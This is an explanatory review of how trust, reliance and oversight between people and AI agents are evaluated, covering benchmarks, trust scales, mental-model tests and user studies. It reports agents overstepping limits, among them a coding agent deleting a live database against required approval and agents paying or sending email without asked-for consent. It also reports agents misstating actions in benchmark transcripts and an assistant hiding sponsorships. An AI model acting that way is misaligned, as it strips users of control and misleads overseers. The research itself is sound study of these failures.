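# Evaluating trust and collaboration between people and AI agents

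## What trust and collaboration mean when an AI agent acts for someone

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and using tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, partly independently of its user. Most current agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A chatbot returns text for its user to act on, whereas an agent can also send emails, change files or spend money itself. Evaluating trust and collaboration between people and agents means finding out whether people understand what an agent is doing, rely on it when they should, notice when it goes wrong, and do better with it than without it. The methods come partly from organisational psychology and partly from decades of research on autopilots and factory controllers.

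No definition of an agent is generally accepted. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Some accounts there defined agents by their use of tools, others by their capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others by continual learning. The organisers recommend treating agency as a matter of degree. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), recent definitions mainly add that the system breaks a complex task into subtasks and carries them out with limited human supervision. Both conditions matter for trust because they move decisions from the user to the system.

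### One trip, from goal to report

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a trip to a three-day conference in Lisbon for under €900, with a hotel near the venue, and to ask before paying for anything non-refundable. The agent turns this goal into a plan to fix the dates, search for flights and hotels, add up the price, and book. It then queries airline sites, drops the cheapest flight because it lands after the opening session, and enters payment details. Finally, it reports an itinerary and a total. The trace is the record of plans, actions and explanations that the agent shows its user, and the traveller may see little else of the work.

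One agent can do all of this, or an agent called an orchestrator can divide the task among other agents and combine their work. For example, it can send the flight search to one agent and the hotel search to another, then pass both results to a third that checks the budget. Orchestration determines which agent or person plans, acts, checks and approves, and in what order. This includes the traveller, so approving the whole plan once is a different orchestration from approving every payment, even if the software is identical.

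Oversight is the person's work of directing, watching, checking and correcting the agent. Here it includes setting the budget, reading the fare rules and cancelling the wrong hotel. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with a programming agent, separates perceived oversight (how well people think they are overseeing the agent) from behavioural oversight (the checks they make) and effective oversight (whether the checks work). Its 36 participants were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Tabassi and colleagues warn that users can also lose meaningful control when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

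### What accuracy and recall leave out

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct. Recall is the share of the items a system should have found that it did find. Say 40 flights are on sale and 5 of them meet the traveller's conditions. An agent that picks out 4 of the 5, and wrongly adds one other, has judged 38 of the 40 correctly:

accuracy = 38/40 = 95%  
recall = 4/5 = 80%

An agent that rejected all 40 flights would still have an accuracy of 87.5%, but its recall would be zero, so evaluators like to see both measures. Many agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) instead use a success rate, which is the share of runs that end in the right state, such as having the right booking in the airline's database.

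An agent can score 100% on every one of these measures and still exceed its authority. Suppose it finds the best flight and pays a non-refundable fare without asking the traveller. The database then looks exactly as it would if the traveller had said yes. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) recounts a more damaging case outside the laboratory, in which a coding agent deleted a live database with records of more than a thousand users, during a freeze on changes and despite instructions that required human approval. A test of the final state would catch that deletion, but it would miss the same disregard for instructions if the outcome happened to be fine.

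*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) estimated how often this happens. The researchers used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under written company rules, and ran three models from 2025 on each task four times. A language model then checked the transcripts for six kinds of fault: breaking policy, misstating policy, claiming actions that never took place, misreporting data, ignoring the customer's wishes and leaving questions unanswered. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one fault. When the researchers disqualified those runs, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, which it had beaten on the original score.

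The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the models under test. The researchers checked all 131 flagged successes on the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them, so there were few false alarms, but this check could not reveal faults the judge had missed. Their rule also treats a small misstatement as severely as an unauthorised charge. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) gives a lower estimate. It puts the share of passing episodes with hidden violations at no more than 15.0% in a run where 40% of episodes passed, and no more than 9.9% in a run where 80.7% did. Neither figure is negligible if the agent can use a credit card. The later paper counted only breaches of the benchmark's own written statements about conduct, a narrower list, which probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates.

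An agent can also get a perfect score and leave its user confused. Suppose it reports that it has booked "the best option within budget". The traveller assumes that the fare includes a suitcase, but the agent compared base fares. The report is correct, yet the traveller arrives at the airport with a false belief. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people, who role-played 165 tasks and then rated the agent on qualities such as efficiency, the flow of the conversation and whether they would use it again. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score was largely unrelated to the quality people perceived. The simulated customers were also more cooperative than real ones, which inflated the agent's success rate. Because the participants were not booking trips of their own, their ratings are better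 evidence of service quality than of trust. Timing also matters, and Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026) write in their *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* that a response may be "correct but mistimed, useful but intrusive".

Then there is the cost of checking:

time saved = time to do the task by hand − (time to instruct + time to check + time to repair)

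If the traveller could book the trip in 35 minutes, but spends 5 writing instructions and another 35 verifying names, dates, baggage rules and cancellation terms, the traveller loses 5 minutes even though the agent made no mistakes. The traveller can't skip the check, because nobody knows beforehand whether the agent will get everything right. Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, describe the same burden in hospitals, where clinicians had to verify fluent but unreliable AI-written summaries and a promised 40% cut in workload often didn't happen. Their evidence for this is second-hand, and they also blame poor fit with existing routines. Success rates don't measure the user's time. Cao and colleagues point out that a success that takes 20 turns of conversation scores the same as one that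 takes 3.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an agent when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of delegating to the agent or accepting its work or advice. Trustworthiness is how dependable the agent actually is. One can easily be present without the others. A traveller may trust an agent but still book trips by hand because planning them is fun, or may distrust it but use it because the company has closed its travel desk. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), on agents in healthcare, calls for evaluations that distinguish trust from trustworthiness, and notes that benchmarks rarely assess what shapes trust, such as clarity about who is liable.

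The standard account of trust comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control them. The paper traces this willingness to three perceived qualities of the other party and to the person's general readiness to trust.

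Ability is skill within a particular domain. An agent may be excellent at finding flights and hopeless on visa rules, so whether someone trusts it depends on the task. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person finds acceptable. An agent gives evidence of integrity when it promises to ask before paying and then asks. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the person good, apart from any profit motive. This ground is awkward to apply to software, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind something like a mentor's attachment to a protégé, and a booking agent may have no such attachment. The practical question for the traveller is whose interests the system serves, for instance whether its maker earns a commission from certain hotels. The three grounds can vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust.

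In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person weighs trust against the perceived risk of the situation and takes the risk only if trust is greater. A traveller whose trust in an agent stays the same may therefore let it buy a €60 train ticket but not an €800 flight. Monitoring, in this model, is a sign that someone is not taking the risk. People can also cooperate without trust, when outside controls protect them or when they have no alternative. Counting how many people use an agent therefore does not measure how many trust it, and Mayer and colleagues concluded that trust has to be measured with a survey or something like it, separate from any record of behaviour.

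### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See (2004) applied this work to machines in *Trust in automation*. They treat trust as an attitude that contributes to an intention, which may then lead to behaviour. This places trust one step earlier than Mayer and colleagues do, but in both accounts reliance comes last and also depends on other factors, such as workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill. As grounds for trust, Lee and See replace ability with performance (what the automation does), integrity with process (how it works) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). The last change mostly resolves the difficulty of attributing benevolence to a machine, since designers have intentions even if their products do not.

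The central idea is calibration, the match between a person's trust and how dependably the agent can do the task at hand. Too much trust is likely to lead to overreliance, where people accept the agent's work or advice even when it is wrong, and too little leads them to reject help that would have served them.

A person's trust in an agent can be accurate on average but wrong for particular tasks. Suppose an agent gets 95% of simple return trips right and 60% of trips through several countries, and a traveller expects it to be right 78% of the time on both. With equal numbers of each, the average expectation is almost exactly correct, but the traveller checks the simple trips too much and the harder ones too little. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They also describe specificity, which is how closely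 trust is tied to a particular function of the system or follows changes in its capability from moment to moment.

They advise designers to design for "appropriate trust not greater trust," and two of their cases show the harm that too much or too little trust can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

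Experiments suggest how people come to trust automation too much. People caught almost all of the automation's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but fewer when they had other tasks at the same time. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. Lee and See suggest a cycle in which people who trust the automation watch it less closely, and so miss failures that would have lowered their trust. A trusting temperament does not seem to be the cause. In a 1993 experiment that they cite, by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of failures in one condition, against 18.7% for low scorers. Trust can also change when capability does not. For example, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. A design that raises trust scores may therefore have no benefit, or may make overreliance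 more likely.

### What evaluators have measured so far

Meimandi and colleagues counted how often evaluations of AI agents include human-centred measures, such as trust, usability or workload. They searched arXiv, a repository of research papers, and Google Scholar for English-language work from January 2023 to April 2025 that proposed or applied a way of evaluating agents. Two reviewers independently screened 138 papers, agreeing on 85%, and a third settled the disagreements; 84 papers qualified. The reviewers then recorded whether each paper used at least one measure from each of four categories. Technical measures, such as task success or speed, appeared in 83% of papers, safety and governance measures in 53%, and human-centred and economic measures in 30% each. Only 15% of papers combined technical and human-centred measures, and 5% tracked anything over time.

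The 30% figure for human-centred measures is generous, because a paper counted even if a language model had stood in for the users, and only 18% of the human-centred measures came from validated instruments. The percentages are also inconsistent. Technical measures appear in 96% of the academic papers and 87% of the industry ones, and human-centred measures in 34% and 57%. The overall shares should fall between those of the two groups, but the reported 83% for technical measures and 30% for human-centred ones are lower than both. The calculations probably used different bases, so the finding that technical measures are more common is more reliable than the exact values. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people using commercial agents, likewise criticises evaluations for concentrating on technical competence and overlooking usability and trust.

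*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* still cited the 83% and 5% figures in February 2026, and the closest newer counts are narrower in scope. *AgentAtlas* (2026) audits 15 agent benchmarks on six aspects. Nine of the benchmarks directly score tool use, two score control and none scores efficiency. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveys a single field, in which 51% of papers report task success, 23% report accuracy and 12% compare the agent with humans. The 12% doesn't measure how many papers studied users, since a researcher can compare an agent with a human expert without observing anyone work with it. Technical measures are still the most common in these newer counts, but the counts don't show whether the human-centred share has grown since April 2025.

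The table pairs the questions an evaluation can ask with the kind of study that answers each.

| Question | Kind of study |
|---|---|
| Does the agent complete the task correctly? | Benchmark scored by accuracy, recall or success rate |
| How far do people say they trust it? | Questionnaire |
| Do people understand what it is trying to do? | Study of how people interpret its actions and trace |
| Do people notice when it is wrong? | Experiment with planted errors, mistakes that researchers put into its work |
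| Do people adopt its preference when several answers are defensible (deference)? | Experiment with randomly assigned advice |
| Who should plan, act, check and approve? | Comparison of orchestrations on the same tasks |
| Do a person and an agent together outperform the better of the two alone (synergy)? | Trial of person alone, agent alone and both together |
| How do trust and reliance change with experience? | Study of the same people over weeks or months |
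| What do people delegate and approve in ordinary use? | Analysis of usage records |

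## Asking people how far they trust an agent

Researchers cannot directly observe a person's willingness to depend on an agent, so they usually ask about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. A questionnaire lists statements, called items, such as "The system is dependable". People rate each item, commonly from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings into a score. When the items cover different aspects of trust, researchers can group them into subscales and average each one separately. Some studies ask only one question, but then an unusual reading of its wording can change the result, and researchers have no related answers to check it against.

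### Building the most common scale

The most common scale in studies of trust in AI dates from the 1990s. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed it with US Air Force funding in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it as a journal article in 2000. The researchers built the scale from words, whereas earlier questionnaires had started from a theory of trust. They gathered 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, and asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English which ones related to trust. They then dropped irrelevant and ambiguous words and added some from the students' own descriptions, which left 96. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. In a final study, participants judged how similar the words in each pair were. The researchers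 used cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, to identify 12 groups of words, and wrote one statement for each group.

Five of the statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system has integrity". To get a single trust score, a researcher reverses the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all 12.

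The case for a single score rests on one result, a correlation of about −0.95 between the words' average ratings for trust and for distrust, where −1 would make them perfect opposites. But this result concerns the meanings of words. Each participant rated the words against either trust or distrust, and nobody was judging a machine. People can know that the two words are opposites and still trust an agent in one respect while distrusting it in another. A further problem, raised in a review in George Mason University's scale database (2025), is that the studies tested single words, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements.

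*Positive bias in the Trust in Automated Systems Survey* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original scale skews answers towards positive ratings. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and note that researchers rarely check the altered version.

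### Checking that the items belong together

The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, which is the extent to which people who give a high rating on one item also give high ratings on the others. In its standardised form it is

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. If the answers are unrelated, alpha is 0. If they rise and fall in perfect step, it is 1, and researchers generally regard anything above 0.8 as good. The number of items matters a great deal. With an average correlation of 0.57, 12 items have an alpha of 0.94, but three items have an alpha of only 0.80.

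*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports four online studies with 902 participants in the United States, which found alphas of 0.94 to 0.95 for the Jian scale. Those values indicate excellent internal consistency, but they don't show that the scale measures one thing. In the same data, the trust and distrust items formed two separate groups.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this on a larger sample of 1,485 people. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In one video the AI worked well and in the other it failed; the failing chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A statistical model with a single trust dimension fitted the ratings poorly. A model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted better, although it still missed the researchers' threshold on one measure of fit.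 Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, whereas perfect opposites would have a correlation of −1. The researchers recommend reporting trust and distrust as separate scores, which had alphas of 0.94 and 0.88.

A single average can give the same score to people with different attitudes to an agent. A traveller who has never used a booking agent might score 4 out of 7, and so might one who is happy with its flight searches but nervous about letting it use a credit card. Both research teams concede that the split could be partly an artefact, because people sometimes misread negative statements. Reporting two scores is still safer, since anyone who doubts the distinction can combine them later.

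Twelve items are also a lot to answer in the middle of a task. McGrath and colleagues therefore made a three-item short form, in which people rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. Its alpha is 0.97, which by the formula above implies an average correlation between items of more than 0.9. People give nearly the same answer to all three items, so the short form is quick and consistent but covers very little of what trust involves.

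### Whether the answers predict behaviour

McGrath and colleagues also asked whether trust scores predict what people intend to do. Participants read a short story about an AI system, filled in the full scale, and rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". In the first two studies, trust and the other factors together explained between 70% and 88% of the variation in intentions, and trust accounted for most of that. But participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting about an imaginary system, and someone who has just called a system unreliable will hesitate to say they would follow it. McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour.

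The link to behaviour looks much weaker. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, talked to an AI, and could then change their minds. Trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance with a standardised coefficient of only 0.21, where 0 would mean no link. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. A generally trusting nature doesn't seem to predict reliance either, according to earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). That paper instead paired the trust users reported after one decision with whether they switched to the AI's answer on the next, which at least measures trust close to the behaviour.

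*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites a finding that people's comfort with delegating contributes more than trust does to their skill in working with agents. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how well people use generative AI, points out that a high or low trust score does not by itself show good judgement. To test whether trust is calibrated, an evaluator has to vary how good the agent is and check whether trust changes with it. Trust did change in the chatbot videos, where the mean was 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the failing one, but the failing chatbot's errors were hard to miss.

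### Why competence and permission need separate questions

Newer scales are designed for language models. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) presents one with an emotional subscale (alpha 0.89) and a cognitive subscale (alpha 0.78). *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used another, which separates trust in a system's competence from trust in its benevolence and integrity. The researchers also tried to separate benevolence from integrity, but kept them together because their correlation was 0.97.

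Measuring integrity separately from competence matters because bad work and bad conduct can produce similarly low scores. In one of McGrath and colleagues' stories, an assistant helped the reader choose a phone plan. When it had previously recommended a plan with poor reception, mean trust on the full scale was 3.38. When it had put sponsored plans at the top of the list without telling the user, mean trust was 2.83. Mean trust in a well-behaved assistant was above 5 in both cases. A company that sees only an average of about 3 can't tell whether to improve its recommendations or to stop hiding its sponsors. Scores on the three-item version were also lower when the assistant hid the sponsorship, but that version has no integrity item to identify the cause.

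Trust in an agent also involves permission, as in the case of the non-refundable fare. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem by keeping the agent's work correct throughout. The paper studies agents that start useful work without a request, and its rating study accompanies Proactivity-Gym, a simulated environment where such agents serve artificial users over several days. Thirty students and professionals read four logs, each covering a simulated week. In one example, a user tells the agent to get confirmation before it adds any review session or reminder to the calendar. On Day 2 the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On Day 4 it adds a session and a reminder first and reports them afterwards. Neither entry conflicts with anything else in the calendar.

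Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at Days 2, 4 and 7. When the agent respected the user's preference, disregarded it, and then respected it again, mean trust was 4.43 on Day 2, fell on Day 4, and was still only 3.43 on Day 7, even though participants rated the agent's final action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. Across all the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting the preference to disregarding it, and rose by 1.27 when the agent started respecting it again.

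Asking too often also counted as disregarding the preference. One participant stopped trusting an agent that twice sought approval after the user had told it not to. But people minded this less than an agent skipping approval the user had required. In separate comparisons, participants chose between an agent that did flawless work but ignored the user's preference and one that respected the preference but left something out. They chose the respectful agent 68.3% of the time when the user had demanded prior approval, but 15.0% of the time when the user had told the agent to go ahead on its own. Evaluators asking about permission should therefore ask whether the agent followed the user's instructions about when to check, and shouldn't treat frequent checking as good in itself.

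The timing and wording of the survey weaken the ratings. Participants read about another person's week in a survey that took 40 to 60 minutes, so they had no time to forget a breach and nothing to lose from it. Before each later rating, they were shown their earlier one, which may have encouraged them to register a reaction to each new event. They also had to consider accuracy, consistency, liking and several other things at once when answering the trust question. The drop can be attributed to permission because the design kept the agent's correctness constant. An AI rater would probably have missed the drop. When Oh and colleagues had language models rate trust in the simulated runs, the ratings correlated at 0.70 with the agent's capability but only 0.23 with whether it had acted as far as the user wanted.

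### Trust in a working agent, task by task

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had people use a real agent instead. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files and send emails from the user's computer. The files were invented, and the emails came from a test account. The five tasks differed in privacy, stakes (how much an error would matter) and reversibility. After each task, the students answered seven questions, each rating a different aspect of the experience from 1 to 5. The researchers wrote the questions themselves because no existing questionnaire covered users' desire to approve individual actions. The table gives the mean ratings for three of the seven aspects.

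| Task | Privacy exposure | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wants agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
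| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Only the email task got unusually low trust ratings. The researchers suggest that trust falls when an action is both irreversible and visible to other people, though they acknowledge that five tasks can't separate those two properties. High stakes can't explain the low ratings, because the submission check had the highest stakes and got ordinary ratings. Privacy exposure was the same for both tasks. The researchers also classed both as irreversible, but in the submission check the agent only named the right file, which the student could verify, whereas the email had already been sent. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect worse work. Every student did the tasks in the same order, which could also have affected the ratings.

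The question about approval revealed more than the question about trust. People's trust in the agent was at least 0.7 points lower for the email than for any other task, and their wish to approve was at least 1.8 points higher. Asking only about trust would have shown just a modest drop.

Pochampally and colleagues call the underlying reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. No rating question measured this directly. Two researchers instead coded the students' written comments, and coded a comment as regret if the student had rated the result as successful but expressed discomfort that the agent had gone ahead. The researchers agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84). All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

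Those counts probably overstate the regret, because the form had a question about the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, and someone who names a risk on request isn't necessarily sorry about what happened. The task was also to draft and send the email. One student admitted having told the agent to send it, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The session log would show only that the agent followed an instruction, so it took self-report to learn that the student hadn't meant the instruction as final approval.

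### When people help to build the agent

Self-report is less dependable when people have helped make what they are rating. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents to represent their preferences about home energy. The agents answered questions on a person's behalf but did not yet act. Each was a language model with a written description of its owner, which Fell first generated from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, answered three test scenarios, and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, Fell updated the description and ran the test again.

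Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell also gave the participants and their agents the same new scenarios separately. Their agreement on which side to take ranged from complete to almost none. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, it was the agent that was in favour. People sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did, and the agents gave strong opinions more often. The agents were also more alike than their owners were, which participants could not have noticed because each saw only one agent.

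Fell suggests several reasons for the high ratings. People tend to find general descriptions accurate when they believe the descriptions are about them, and they value things they helped to make. Some may also have liked an agent that sounded more public-spirited than they did. Perhaps the simplest reason is that participants had mostly seen their agent succeed, because they could fix its failures during the interview. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine". No group received a finished agent without helping to build it, so the study can't show how much of the enthusiasm came from taking part.

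Some of the mismatches also arose because people's views on unfamiliar subjects shift. One participant opposed a discounted energy tariff in the interview and had the agent's description changed to reflect that, but was neutral about a similar proposal in the later survey. Changes of mind would not explain why the agents all leaned the same way on car charging, however. The participants gave their ratings without seeing how their agents had answered the new scenarios, and asking them again once they had seen those answers would have been a much harder test.

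## Studying how people interpret an agent's intentions

Researchers study people's mental models to find out what they think an agent is trying to do, which a trust score doesn't show. A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does and why. People use it to explain the system's behaviour and guess what it will do next. For example, one traveller may believe that a booking agent looks for the cheapest trip, while another believes that it looks for the most convenient one.

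A whole mental model is too vague to mark right or wrong, but an evaluator can divide it into four parts and ask about each. For the Lisbon trip, the questions might be these:

| Part | Question to the traveller | What to check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What is the agent trying to achieve? | The conditions it applies when it chooses between options |
| Next action | What will it do next? | The next entry in its log |
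| Permission | Would it buy a non-refundable fare without asking? | What it does when such a fare comes up |
| Reason | Why did it drop the cheapest flight? | A rerun in which that flight lands earlier |

People can be right about one part of an agent's intention and wrong about another. A traveller may know what the agent is looking for and still not expect it to pay without asking. The agent's reason is the hardest part to check, because a log records only actions, and the agent's explanation is generated text that may not be accurate. Changing one fact and running the task again gives better evidence. If the agent still drops the flight when its landing time is changed to before the opening session, the landing time was probably not the reason. Agents can act differently on identical requests, so this test needs more than one rerun.

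### Four methods, from loosest to strictest

Researchers can interview people about what they think an agent does and why. Interviews can cover months of experience and reveal misunderstandings that researchers didn't think to look for. In *Atlas*, for instance, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who leave agents running for long periods, and all of them described difficulty recovering what an agent had decided and why. But people forget things and remember events as neater than they were, and researchers can't check these accounts from the interview alone.

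In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking while they use the agent, and the researcher records the screen. They interpret the agent before they know how the task will end, so hindsight affects them less. The recording also lets the researcher notice when someone's commentary doesn't match what the agent is doing. However, people say only what occurs to them, so they may never mention permission.

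In a prediction test, the researcher pauses the agent and asks every participant what it will do next, and the answer is either right or wrong. In an experiment for *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched three earlier runs by a scripted agent in a simple grid world, then the first 19 actions of a new run, and predicted the next five steps. A correct prediction doesn't prove that someone understands the agent, because they may just know the task. For example, anyone who has booked a few trips can guess that a search comes before a payment. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), a dataset of people working together, addresses a similar problem by recording, for each action, what each person thought the team's goal and their partner's intent were. Its tests of language models score predictions of a person's thinking separately from predictions of the person's next move.

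In the strictest method, the user writes down what the agent did, and the researcher checks every statement against the automatic log of the agent's tool calls. This covers the whole run, including steps the user never saw. It also reveals when someone has simply repeated an incorrect summary from the agent.

### Legible and predictable behaviour

Robotics researchers distinguish two ways in which behaviour can be easy to interpret. Behaviour is legible if an observer can infer the goal from the actions, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect the actions. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argued that the two properties are fundamentally different, because the observer reasons in opposite directions, and that they often conflict. Earlier work had often treated legibility as a result of predictable motion.

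When a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups that stand close together, anyone who knows the goal would expect a straight path, but for much of the way the arm could be heading for either cup. Swinging out wide to the left reveals the goal almost at once, although nobody would have expected the detour. Dragan and colleagues modelled an observer who assumes that the robot acts efficiently and so considers inefficient movements unlikely for a given goal. Their experiments supported the models and confirmed that moving as people expect can conflict with making the goal clear.

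*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives a measure for each property, where P is the probability that an observer would assign:

predictability = average over all steps of log P(this step, given the actual goal and the situation)  
legibility at time t = P(the actual goal, given the motion up to time t)

An overall legibility score combines the values from the whole movement, with more weight on the early ones, because recognising the goal sooner is more useful. For example, if an observer gives the left cup a 50% chance after one second of the straight path and 90% after one second of the wide one, the wide path is more legible, even if each of its steps was less likely in advance.

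In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had a robot exaggerate its motion by deliberately departing from the expected path, with a limit on how surprising the motion could be. People inferred the robot's goal better when the exaggeration stayed within this limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports later experiments on a shared physical task, which suggest that legible and predictable motion improves both performance and ratings such as trust and comfort.

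The distinction applies to software agents too. Sorting flights by price is what most people would expect a booking agent to do first, but it doesn't reveal whether the goal is "find the cheapest flight" or "find the cheapest flight that lands before the opening session". If the agent has the second goal, filtering by arrival time first would be more legible. An agent can also have an obvious goal but be unpredictable, for example if it keeps switching between hotel sites. Evaluators should therefore show some people the actions and ask them to infer the goal, and tell others the goal and ask them to predict the actions.

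The comparison with robots has limits. A robot arm can reach only a few objects, so the observer has only a few possible goals to consider, whereas a software agent could be pursuing almost any goal. Software agents also usually state their goals, which helps the observer only if the statements are accurate.

### Scoring one traveller's predictions

In a hypothetical study, a researcher pauses the agent ten times while it books the Lisbon trip. Each time, the traveller predicts the agent's next action from a list of six: search, read a page, compare options, ask the user, pay, or report.

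| Pause | Traveller's prediction | Agent's log | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Search | Yes |
| 2 | Read | Read | Yes |
| 3 | Compare | Read | No |
| 4 | Search | Search | Yes |
| 5 | Read | Read | Yes |
| 6 | Compare | Read | No |
| 7 | Compare | Compare | Yes |
| 8 | Ask | Pay | No |
| 9 | Pay | Pay | Yes |
| 10 | Report | Report | Yes |

The traveller got 7 out of 10 right. Picking at random from six actions would average 17%, but this is too easy a baseline, because agents spend so much of their time reading pages. Someone who said "read" at every pause would have scored 40% without understanding anything. A fairer score is the share of the remaining distance that the traveller covered:

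score above guessing = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

On this scale, 0 means no better than always saying "read", and 1 means every answer was right. In a real study, the researcher should work out the most common action from earlier runs, since a guesser wouldn't know the totals for the current run. Ten pauses are also too few to say much about one person, because a guesser with a 40% chance of being right each time would get seven or more right about 5% of the time.

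The three mistakes also differ in importance. At pauses 3 and 6, the traveller only underestimated how much the agent would read. At pause 8, the traveller expected a question, but the agent paid for a non-refundable flight. The traveller correctly predicted the hotel payment at pause 9, which suggests they had changed their mind about what the agent would do without asking, but by then the flight was already paid for. An overall score treats these mistakes as equal, so researchers should separately report predictions about whether the agent will ask permission. Pausing a run also makes people watch more closely than they normally would.

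### What first-time users misread

Most studies of people using real agents rely on interviews and think-aloud sessions. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 31 people in the United States who had never used an agent tried two commercial products from 2025: OpenAI's Operator, which controlled a web browser, and Manus, a general-purpose agent. Each person attempted two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each, making 62 attempts in total. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Participants thought aloud on a recorded video call and gave an interview at the end. The interviewer mostly declined to explain the interface.

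Some participants misunderstood what the agent needed them to do. While making slides, Operator repeatedly prompted them to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. They were meant to hand back control after signing in, but some thought the prompt meant they should make the slides themselves. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". Others expected to give the agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, which the agent then treated as the entire task.

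Seeing more of the agent's work didn't necessarily help. One participant read "scrolling down" and "clicking element" in Manus's running log and couldn't tell whether these entries were normal or a sign of trouble. Another wondered whether the agent would work faster with the log turned off. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, and many didn't notice when Operator was failing, because it usually froze without an error message. They blamed incompatible websites, their own security settings or themselves.

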